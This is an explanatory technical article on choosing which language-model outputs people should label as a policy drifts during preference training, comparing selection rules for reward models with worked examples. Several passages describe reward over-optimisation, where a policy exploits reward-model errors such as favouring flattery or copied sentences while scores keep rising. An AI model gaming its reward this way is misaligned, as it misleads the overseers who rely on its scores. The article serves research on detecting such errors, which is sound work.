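# Choosing which model outputs people should label as a policy changes

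## Why a reward model needs new labels as the policy changes

Preference training uses people's choices between a language model's answers to shape how it writes. Developers use it where no program can check the answer, for example to make summaries more readable or refusals more reasonable. A model writes far more answers during training than people could read, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a sample of human judgements and use it to score the rest. Its scores are most reliable for answers similar to those people have already judged. But training changes the answers, and people have time to judge only some of the new ones, so researchers have proposed several rules for choosing which to judge. Unless a rule reliably picks out the answers that the reward model scores wrongly, the errors may go unnoticed while the scores keep rising. A rule that does this would let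 people supervise a changing model with a modest number of judgements.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which in reinforcement learning means whatever chooses the actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. The model generates two responses to a prompt, and a person's choice of the better one is a preference label. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the full process at OpenAI. Labellers chose among four responses, though pairs later became usual. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make the policy more likely to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

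A reward model gives each response a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten points to every response's score for a given prompt changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between two scores.

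The policy then trains on a combined objective:

maximise: average r − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average, over responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. A response that has become eight times as probable contributes ln 8, or about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.2 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues said one reason for the penalty was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty can only slow the drift, though, because the policy has to move away from the reference to improve.

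Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the log ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Developers can therefore replace the reward scores with β times the log ratios and train the policy directly on the labels. The policy still contains an implicit reward model, and its labels can also go out of date because the original method uses a fixed set of responses from the reference model.

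Best-of-N selection changes the outputs users receive without changing the policy's parameters. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning typically shifts the output distribution much further, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does. An experiment with best-of-N is therefore a fairly mild test of drift.

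### How drift produces errors

Developers fit the reward model on one distribution of responses and then use it to score another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that more labels from the old distribution may not help. Even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses, fitting would find the parameters that best match human judgement on those responses. If no parameters match it exactly, the fitted model will be less accurate on responses that the starting policy rarely writes, and the later policy may write those often. Different parameters would suit the later policy better, but fitting to the starting policy's responses won't find them, however many are labelled.

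This argument depends on the assumption that the reward model cannot represent human judgement perfectly. If it could, unlimited labels on the old policy's outputs would in principle be enough. But real datasets are finite, so even a perfectly flexible reward model would have few labelled examples of the kinds of output the old policy rarely produced.

Optimisation adds a second problem. The reward model overrates some unfamiliar responses and underrates others, and training makes the overrated ones more common and the underrated ones rarer. If sixteen responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of random error, best-of-16 returns the one with the largest error in its favour. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection over many updates, and can end in over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

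According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a family of chat models, reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new distribution of samples. Meta therefore gathered fresh comparisons using the latest models before each new round of tuning, collecting more than 1.4 million in weekly batches. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested the effect directly and found that accuracy fell as prompts and responses moved away from the training data. The reward model was also overconfident on responses just outside the training data, although on very distant responses its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. This overconfidence is a problem for preference training, where the policy moves in small steps and a penalty holds it near its starting point.

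Drift doesn't always make a reward model unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter policy through 100 training steps and checked all 25,600 responses in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This is good evidence that a policy can drift without inflating its rewards, at least in a short run on questions with right answers. Open-ended writing probably leaves more room for responses that merely look good. In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, collecting labels throughout training was important for summarisation but made no real difference on simpler style tasks.

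An alternative to collecting new labels is to reweight the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to write than the old policy was. With a one-billion-parameter policy on a summarisation task, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy, which may account for much of the gain. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also has a more basic limit. If the old policy never wrote a certain kind of response, the old labels contain no comparisons of it to reweight.

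### Doubt that labels can remove, and doubt that they can't

Suppose a nephew choosing photographs for a family album has learned his relatives' taste from a hundred beach pictures, and he can't tell which of two skiing pictures they will prefer. He asks three of them, and they all choose the same one, which tells him something about their taste in skiing pictures. His doubt was epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. He then asks about two nearly identical shots of a sunset. The relatives split evenly, and would keep doing so however many he asked. His doubt about the sunset pictures is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the variability of the judgements themselves.

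Preference data contain many pairs that are hard to judge. For *Llama 2*, Meta's labellers recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. On helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 80.7% of pairs where one response was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors by the reward model may explain some of this drop, but people also agreed with each other less on pairs of similar responses. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses, they matched one another's choices only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) points out that even perfectly reliable and confident annotators may give the same item different labels.

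The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated in theory. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, gives the standard split. Total variance is the sum of an epistemic part, the variance between the predictions of plausible models, and an aleatoric part, the average of the label variances those models predict.

Suppose two reward models fit the existing labels equally well. If both give response A a 50% chance of being preferred to response B, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one model gives A 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric. A label would be far more informative in the second case, even though the average prediction is the same in both. If both models give A 90% but people prefer B, the epistemic part is zero, so the calculation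 doesn't reveal that both models are wrong.

### The label budget and random selection

According to Lambert, one human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. He describes human labels as noisy with little bias and AI labels as the reverse, so using AI labels tends to introduce systematic errors. Human labels also take planning, because companies buy them on contracts that deliver weekly batches. A smaller contract costs about $500,000. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a training run scored two million responses, but people answered only about 60,000 queries.

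Deciding how to use such a budget is a problem in active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples get labelled. The procedure for choosing is called a selection rule. Some rules favour pairs for which one reward model's prediction is uncertain or several models' predictions differ, and others favour pairs unlike those already labelled. The baseline for all of them is random selection, which draws pairs uniformly at random from the candidates. A fair comparison gives every rule the same number of labels, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) does in testing one rule against random selection.

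Random selection is a strong baseline when the candidates are on-policy, meaning that the current policy generated them. A random sample then changes as the policy changes, and it covers each kind of response in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Labeling the sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how often the reward model disagrees with people. A rule that selects difficult pairs needs a statistical correction to give such an estimate.

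### What a label is for

People can use a preference label to make the reward model more accurate, improve the policy, or find where the reward model is wrong. The best pair of outputs to label for one purpose may be a poor choice for another.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) distinguishes methods that choose labels to improve the policy from those that choose them to improve the preference model. These aims can lead to opposite choices. For fitting a reward model, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) propose rules that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, reasoning that a clear contrast gives a good signal for fine-tuning the policy. The two approaches don't contradict each other, but testing a method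 for one aim gives little information about how well it serves the other.

A better reward model does not always yield a better policy. In the runs of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote answers in groups of eight, and in 57% of the groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Even accurate rewards for those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors can help policy training.

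Oversight depends most on knowing where the errors are, even before anyone can fix them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track responses that earn unusually high reward but have weak independent support, and to evaluate the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. Labeling one such response may barely change average accuracy but still reveal a flaw that the policy would exploit more with further training. This kind of checking is easier when the reward model is separate from the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation among the benefits of that separation.

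### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied selection rules, and the uncertainty estimates behind them, in six main ways. Each has a blind spot.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Derive how many labels a rule needs under stated assumptions | Whether real labellers and neural networks meet the assumptions |
| Replays on stored labels | Hide the labels in an existing dataset and reveal those a rule picks | How the rule fares once the policy writes new kinds of response |
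| Tests of uncertainty estimates | Check whether a reward model errs more often where it is less confident | Whether labelling the doubtful pairs would repair the errors |
| Simulated training loops | Let another model supply the labels as the policy trains | Whether people would have given the same labels |
| Training runs with human labellers | Collect people's labels during training and ask people to judge the result | Faults that the labellers themselves miss |
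| Audits | Search for wrongly scored responses, or have people check a random sample | How common an error is (searches); very rare errors (random samples) |

Simulation is popular because it makes true scores easy to get. Ackermann and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained a smaller reward model on its labels. They could then compute the gold score of anything the policy wrote, though that score counts as the truth even where the gold model is wrong.

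Human labellers have a similar weakness. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and that labellers clearly preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. One explanation they offered was that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

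## How each selection rule picks its pairs

Most selection rules work inside the same loop. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the rule scores the possible pairs, and people label the pairs with the highest scores. Developers then retrain the reward model on the old and new labels and repeat the loop. The rules differ mainly in how they score a pair, and *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) sets out most of them in a common notation.

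Before a selection rule is applied, someone has to decide which pairs it can choose from. Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round and ten responses to each, which gave 45 pairs per prompt and 22,500 per round. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts raised the total to about 25 million pairs, too many to score, so they drew 20,000 at random. Rare kinds of response can be lost at this stage, however good the rule is. Candidates can also come from models other than the policy. Melikidze and colleagues took theirs from 30 open-weight models, which adds variety but doesn't track any one policy as it changes.

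Some rules pick from all the candidates and may skip a prompt. Others pick one pair for every prompt, so they determine only which two responses people compare.

The same three pairs will serve to compare the rules. Four reward models, trained on the same labels, give these probabilities that people prefer response A to response B:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
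| Pair 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Pair 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

People prefer B in pair 3, so all four models are confidently wrong. Errors like this one are the most important for oversight to catch, because training would push the policy towards responses like A.

### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling needs only one reward model. It picks the pairs whose predicted preference p is closest to 0.5. An equivalent version picks the pairs with the highest entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the label is:

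h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.19 bits at 0.97. It falls steadily as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so both versions rank pairs in the same order. Equal scores give p = 0.5, so the rule picks the pairs with the smallest reward gaps. It also takes very little compute, because the reward model scores each response only once, and ten scores are enough to rank all 45 pairs.

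If the prediction is the four models' average, pairs 1 and 2 tie at 0.50 and pair 3 comes last. A developer with only model 1 would pick pair 1, because model 1 puts pair 2 at 0.10, which looks settled. Neither calculation shows that the uncertainty about pair 1 is almost all aleatoric, while half the uncertainty about pair 2 is epistemic, meaning more labels could reduce it.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explained why entropy-based selection can keep returning to noisy examples. The method came from regression problems with the same noise everywhere, where the model has most to learn from the most unpredictable measurement. Preference labels are noisier for some pairs than for others, so high entropy may reflect only noise. Some implementations make this worse by averaging the four models' separate entropies.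 Pair 1 then scores 1.00 bits and pair 2 only 0.60, so the rule ranks pair 1 higher even though the models have least to learn from it.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all fit the labels reasonably well but may differ elsewhere. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used one to choose which video clips of simulated robots and Atari games people should compare. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had three reward models predict the preferred clip in each pair, and sent people the pairs with the highest variance:

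variance = average of (p_k − p̄)² over the models k, where p̄ is their average prediction

The variance is 0.0002 for pair 1, 0.125 for pair 2 and 0.00005 for pair 3. Disagreement therefore breaks the tie left by uncertainty sampling and picks pair 2. But it ranks pair 3 last because the models make the same error.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models under the name infomax. For each prompt, the language model generates 100 responses, which make 4,950 pairs, and infomax sends the pair with the highest variance for labeling. Each ensemble member scores each response only once, so most of the computation goes into generating the responses. The published pseudocode computes preferences as R/(R + R′), without the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is presumably a slip, since the training loss in the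 same paper includes them.

Melikidze and colleagues also call one of their rules infomax, but it uses a different formula. For each response, they average the ensemble's scores and set upper and lower bounds a fixed number of standard deviations above and below that average. For each pair of responses A and B, they then calculate the probability that A is preferred in the most favourable case for A (A's upper bound and B's lower bound) and in the least favourable case (A's lower bound and B's upper bound). The rule picks the pair for which these two probabilities differ most.

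The formula can show uncertainty about a preference even when the models agree on it. If one model scores A at 2 and B at 1 while another scores them at 5 and 4, both give A a 73% chance of being preferred, so the variance of the predicted preference is zero. Yet bounds one standard deviation from the average run from 2 to 5 for A and from 1 to 4 for B, so the probability that people prefer A appears to lie between 12% and 98%. The two models' scores differ only by a constant shift, which has no effect on Bradley-Terry probabilities. *RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a training penalty that pulls every model's scores towards zero.

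### How developers build an ensemble

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal an error only if they don't all make it, so how the members are made to differ matters a lot. The simplest method is to train the same network several times on the same labels with different random seeds, which set the starting values of any new layers and the order of the training examples.

Developers can also train each member on a bootstrapped dataset, made by drawing labels at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size. Some labels appear twice or more, and about 37% don't appear at all. Christiano and colleagues trained their three models this way. If a prediction depends on a handful of labels, members trained without those labels will tend to predict something else.

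Training several full copies of a large language model is expensive, so most recent work shares one pretrained model. The developer freezes it, runs every response through it once, and stores the features, which are the numbers in its last layer. Several small networks, called heads, then learn to turn those features into scores. Because the features are already stored, the heads train quickly even when the frozen model has tens of billions of parameters. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used heads of a few million parameters each.

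Small heads that learn from the same features may end up nearly identical. *RewardUQ* describes a common remedy, a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting values. The heads still converge where there are enough labels to outweigh the penalty, but where labels are scarce, each head stays near its starting values and they give different scores.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices throughout the frozen network, so members can differ in their features as well as in how they score them. Dropout takes less compute than an ensemble and can substitute for one. It switches off a random set of units each time the network scores a response, and the repeated passes stand in for different models. Pretraining each member separately takes the most compute and makes even their starting features different.

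| Method | What differs between members | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Starting values of new layers, order of examples | Pretrained network, all the labels |
| Bootstrapped data | Which labels each member learns from | Pretrained network, habits common to the labellers |
| Small heads | Starting values of each head | Frozen features, all the labels |
| LoRA adapters | Small changes throughout the network | Pretrained starting point, all the labels |
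| Dropout | Which units are switched off | Every trained parameter |
| Separate pretraining | The whole network | All the labels |

Pair 3 could arise under any of these methods. If the frozen features are the same for a sound argument and a merely confident one, each head must give both the same score. Separate pretraining might fix that, but it wouldn't help if the labellers had rewarded confidence, because every member would learn from the labels to do the same. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation labellers clearly preferred copied sentences, and their labels could have misled any ensemble in this way.

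A developer can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble by using the Laplace approximation. The developer trains a single head, then calculates how far its weights could move before it fit the labels noticeably worse. This gives a bell-shaped distribution over possible heads, and a formula uses that distribution to compute the uncertainty of any score directly. The formula is closely related to the coverage rules described below.

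### Expected information gain

Variance is a convenient measure of disagreement, but it doesn't directly measure how much we would learn from a label. Houlsby and colleagues started from expected information gain, which measures this directly. For a reward model, it is how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, measured as entropy.

Calculating this directly would be hopeless for a large model. The developer would have to update the reward model for every candidate pair and for both possible answers, or 45,000 times for the 22,500 pairs in a round of the kind Shen and colleagues ran. But information gain is symmetrical. What the label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label, and the second quantity needs only predictions from the current models:

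information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p_k)

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. A pair scores high when the average prediction is uncertain but the ensemble members' individual predictions are confident, which can happen only if those predictions disagree. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

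For pair 2, the average prediction p̄ is 0.50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The members' predictions of 0.10 and 0.90 have an entropy of 0.47 bits each, and 0.20 and 0.80 have 0.72 bits each, for an average of 0.60. The information gain is the difference, about 0.40 bits. For pair 1, the entropy of the average prediction is almost equal to the members' average entropy, so the gain is about 0.0006 bits. Pair 3 has a slightly larger gain than pair 1, 0.0013 bits, although its variance is lower. When disagreement is small, information gain is roughly proportional to the variance divided by p̄(1 − p̄), so it gives more weight to disagreement among confident models. That extra weight is far too small to get pair 3 labelled while pairs like pair 2 remain.

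#### Why a batch needs more than the top scores

These scores assume that the reward model learns from each label before the rule chooses the next pair, but with human labels the rule usually has to choose a whole batch at once. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), the usual practice is to score each candidate separately and choose those with the highest scores. If the pool contains several near-copies of pair 2, they all score about 0.40 bits and all go to the labellers.

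The second copy adds much less information than the first. Suppose the first label favours A. The developer can then reweight the four models by how well they predicted it, giving them weights of 0.05, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.40. Their weighted prediction for another copy rises to 0.75, and the information gain drops to about 0.22 bits. The gain drops by the same amount if the first label favours B. Together, the two copies therefore provide about 0.62 bits, although their separate scores add up to 0.81.

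BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole, which removes the double counting but takes far more computation. Twenty two-way labels have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Melo and colleagues considered even step-by-step approximations to the joint calculation impractical for preference models at this scale, so they added a separate term to spread out the chosen pairs.

### Double Thompson sampling

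A developer who mainly wants good responses has little reason to learn exactly how bad the poor ones are. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax may spend labels on a response that earlier feedback has already ruled out, simply because its exact score is still uncertain. Double Thompson sampling avoids this by comparing only responses that might be the best. Their version works as follows:

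1. The language model writes N responses to a prompt.
2. The rule draws one reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the response that model scores highest.
3. It draws reward models again until one gives a different top response.
4. If a set number of draws all give the same response, it picks the second response at random.

If three of four reward models rank response X first and the fourth ranks Y first, people will almost always compare X with Y. A response that no model ranks first can be picked only by the random choice in step 4. The rule uses only each drawn model's top response, so it never has to score the 4,950 possible pairs.

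The method comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016). In a dueling bandit problem, a system repeatedly compares two options from a fixed list and learns only which one won. Wu and Liu counted how often each option had beaten each of the others, drew plausible win rates from those counts, and used confidence bounds to drop options that were unlikely to be the best. Language models rarely write the same response twice, so there are no counts to keep, and Dwaracherla and colleagues drew from an ensemble of reward models instead. They also left out the step that drops weak options. Wu and Liu's system could compare the winner with itself, which is harmless when the aim is to avoid showing poor options. The language model version requires two different responses because comparing a response with itself would waste a label.

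Double Thompson sampling may catch an error like pair 3 even though the ensemble is unanimous. If all four models rank response A first among the candidates, A is always the first response in the pair, and step 4 pairs it with a random rival. People who dislike A will then usually choose the rival. The rule can therefore expose a shared error when the models rank the overrated response first, which is also when the policy would exploit the error most. But a good response that every model underrates will almost never reach a labeller.

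Melikidze and colleagues also tested MaxMinLCB, a similar but more cautious rule. It picks the response with the best worst-case chance against its toughest rival and pairs it with that rival. Their own quality-gap rules pair a strong response with a weak one. A rule that picked the largest predicted gap would send pair 3 for labeling before pairs 1 and 2, but it would also send many pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly.

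### Coverage by experimental design

Coverage-based rules measure how much a candidate pair differs from the pairs people have already labelled. One family comes from experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing which measurements to take. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019) adapt it to comparisons in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*.

The rule treats the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. Subtracting the features of B from those of A gives the pair's feature difference, x, a list of numbers showing how the two responses differ. The labels collected so far are summarised by an information matrix:

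M = λI + the sum of x xᵀ over all labelled pairs

The constant λ gives every direction a small starting value. Each labelled pair then adds to M in the direction in which its two responses differ. The determinant of M is large when the labels pin down all the feature weights well. A D-optimal design is the set of pairs that makes it as large as possible. For one more pair, the increase in its logarithm has a simple form:

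gain = ln det(M + x xᵀ) − ln det M = ln(1 + xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

Suppose a reward model has two features, length and flattery. The labelled pairs have differed a lot in length but very little in flattery, so M is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). A pair that differs by one unit of length has x = (1, 0) and a gain of ln 1.01, or 0.01. The responses in pair 3 are equally long, but A is more flattering, so x = (0, 1) and the gain is ln 2, or 0.69. The rule would send pair 3 to people despite the reward models' confidence, because the calculation doesn't use their predictions.

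The calculation also gives a lower gain to near-copies of pairs already labelled. After people label pair 3, M becomes diag(100, 2), and a second pair with the same feature difference has a gain of ln 1.5, or 0.41.

#### How confidence can hide the error again

Many versions of the rule weight each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the current model's predicted probability that one output is preferred to the other. The weight is 0.25 for an even pair, where p is 0.5, and close to zero for a lopsided one, where p is near 0 or 1. Shen and colleagues derive this weight from Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how much information data provide about a model's parameters. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about how good either player is.

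In pair 3, p is 0.97 and the weight is 0.029. With the same matrix M, the gain falls from 0.69 to ln 1.029, or about 0.03. Another pair, with feature difference (1, 0.5), is rated 50:50 by the reward model. Its gain is 0.23 without weights, a third of pair 3's, but 0.06 with them, twice pair 3's, so people would label this ambiguous pair first. The weight would be reasonable if the reward model's prediction on pair 3 were right, but that prediction is the error people need to find, and the weight again makes it hard to find.

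Some developers drop the weights just to save computing time. The weights depend on the reward model's current parameters, so the developer has to recompute the whole sum each time the model changes. Without them, each new label only adds one term to M. *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights for this reason. A useful side effect is that the reward model's confidence can no longer push pair 3 down the list.

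Coverage and ensemble disagreement should often give similar results. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, xᵀM⁻¹x also approximates the variance of the predicted reward gap given the labels. This value is 1 for pair 3, and including the weights in M could only raise it. But the four models' predicted gaps have a variance of about 0.06. The models agree much more closely than they should given the labels, probably because of something they share. Comparing the two values could therefore be a useful check on an ensemble.

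#### What the feature difference leaves out

The gain depends on how the two responses differ, which can be a problem when a policy drifts. Suppose training has made all its responses more flattering. If A and B flatter equally, the flattery cancels in the subtraction and adds nothing to the pair's gain. This is correct, because a choice between two equally flattering answers can't show whether people like flattery. But a pool drawn entirely from the current policy may then contain no pair that could expose the change. Comparing a new response with one from an earlier policy would restore the difference. Comparisons across prompts, which Shen and colleagues also allow, could do the same.

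The results also depend on the features. If the network doesn't represent flattery, pair 3 has a feature difference of zero and the rule ignores it. Shen and colleagues list this dependence on informative features as a limitation. They recompute the last-layer features after each round of training, so the measure of coverage changes as the reward model learns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, adds that these methods often rely on a local approximation to a nonlinear reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good the approximation is.

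#### Choosing the pairs in practice

Finding the best set of pairs exactly is computationally intractable, so Guo and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the pair with the largest gain and updates M⁻¹. The resulting set provably achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible total gain. With N responses, d features and K pairs to choose, a simple implementation takes on the order of N²d²K steps.

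Most of that work is unnecessary, because the same N responses appear in all the pairs. Guo and colleagues first multiply each response's features by a matrix U, where UᵀU = M⁻¹. The quantity xᵀM⁻¹x is then the squared distance between the two transformed responses. This and other speedups let them choose from more than 100 million pairs with 400 features in under an hour, compared with more than ten days for the simple program.

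Shen and colleagues use a faster method. They start with every candidate included, calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. Because this method scores each pair separately, it gives identical pairs the same score and can select both, whereas the greedy method lowers the value of the second after picking the first. Their basic rule considers only the new batch, but they also offer a "past-aware" version that adds the information from earlier labels.

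D-optimal design is one of several related criteria. A-optimal design minimises the average uncertainty of the feature weights, and G-optimal design minimises the uncertainty of predictions for particular new examples. G-optimality could suit a drifting policy, since a developer could use the policy's latest responses as the examples, but Shen and colleagues preferred D-optimality partly because it doesn't require anyone to specify examples. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024), which extends the method to rankings of several items, uses the classical result that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction uncertainty, xᵀM⁻¹x, over all the candidate pairs.

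In all these formulas, the gain is known before anyone answers because M doesn't depend on which response wins. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) uses a model in which the answer affects the gain, so its rule picks the pair with the largest expected increase in the log-determinant.

### Coverage by distance and density

A simpler approach treats each candidate as a point in feature space and looks for points far from any labelled one. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a rule of this kind for image classifiers, known as core-set selection. It chooses a batch that makes the covering radius as small as possible:

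covering radius = the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest labelled point

This is known as the k-centre problem. Solving it exactly is too slow for large pools, so the usual method repeatedly picks the candidate farthest from its nearest labelled point. Suppose the labelled points lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the candidates lie at 2, 5, 9 and 20. The method picks 20 first, because it is 10 units from the nearest labelled point, and then 5. Each step compares the remaining candidates only with the newest choice, so the running time grows with the number of candidates times the number of picks.

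The candidate at 20 may be an example of a new style that the policy is beginning to adopt, or it may be gibberish that the policy wrote once, and we can't tell which from distance alone. Clustering groups the candidates by their features and takes a typical member of each group, so one strange response has less influence. For the same reason, clustering may miss a new habit while it is still rare, when correcting it would be easiest.

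Melo and colleagues use density. For each prompt they measure D, twice the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not. They then count the labelled prompts within half that distance, n, and calculate:

density score = ln D − ψ(n + 1) / d

Here d is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt gets a high score if it lies in a sparse region and has few labelled neighbours. The distances never change, so the developer calculates them once. Each time a prompt joins the batch, its neighbours' counts rise and their scores fall, which spreads out the choices with almost no extra computation.

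The density score depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change if the policy starts answering old prompts in a new way. It can guide labelling towards unfamiliar questions, but another part of the rule has to detect policy drift.

### Hybrid rules

In Melo and colleagues' full method, called BAL-PM, that other part is information gain, calculated with an ensemble of small heads:

score = information gain + β × density score

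The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Within a batch, the information gain stays fixed and only the density score changes. This avoids the joint calculation that makes BatchBALD take so much compute, while still making the rule less likely to choose many similar prompts.

Because BAL-PM adds the terms, it can select an error like pair 3. Pair 2's information gain is 0.28 higher than pair 3's, in natural logarithms. With β at 1 and equal counts of labelled neighbours, BAL-PM would select pair 3 over pair 2 if the neighbours of pair 3's prompt were about a third farther away than those of pair 2's. But it would do so because the prompt was unusual, and it would probably leave the same error unlabelled on a common prompt.

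Other hybrids apply one test after another. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the entropy of the policy's own output distribution along with the reward gap, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a two-stage rule modelled on it. This entropy measures how varied the policy's responses to a prompt are, so it can be high even when the reward model ranks every response correctly. The order of the stages matters because a pair that fails the first test never reaches the second. If the first stage kept only pairs on which the ensemble disagreed, it would discard pair 3 before a later stage could select it for coverage.

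## What can be proved about selection rules

Most proofs about selection rules depend on coverage, which is how well the labelled data span the responses of the policy that people want to trust. A reward model that is accurate on its training data will also be accurate on the policy's responses if coverage is good, but it can be wrong about most of the policy's current responses if coverage is poor.

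### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) assume that the labelled responses come from the reference policy. For each response, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference. The coverage constant C is the largest of these ratios. If C is 5, no response is more than five times as likely under the new policy as under the reference, so moving to the new policy can multiply the reward model's average squared error by at most five.

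The resulting guarantee is that if the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε, the trained policy falls short of the best possible value of the training objective by at most a constant times C√ε.

The guarantee requires global coverage for DPO, meaning that the ratio stays below C for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model requires only local coverage, where the ratio stays below C for policies within some KL divergence of the reference.

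An example with three responses shows why DPO needs more. Suppose the reference policy writes X half the time, Y half the time and Z never. People like X and Y equally, so the best policy is the reference. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the implicit rewards of both X and Y lowers their probabilities to about 0.45 each, and the remaining 10% or so goes to Z. Labels can't reveal the error, because it is the same for X and Y and cancels when people compare them. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference never writes Z. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling from the policy during training and penalising divergence from the reference in those samples. If the reward scores all lie between −R and R, the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β.

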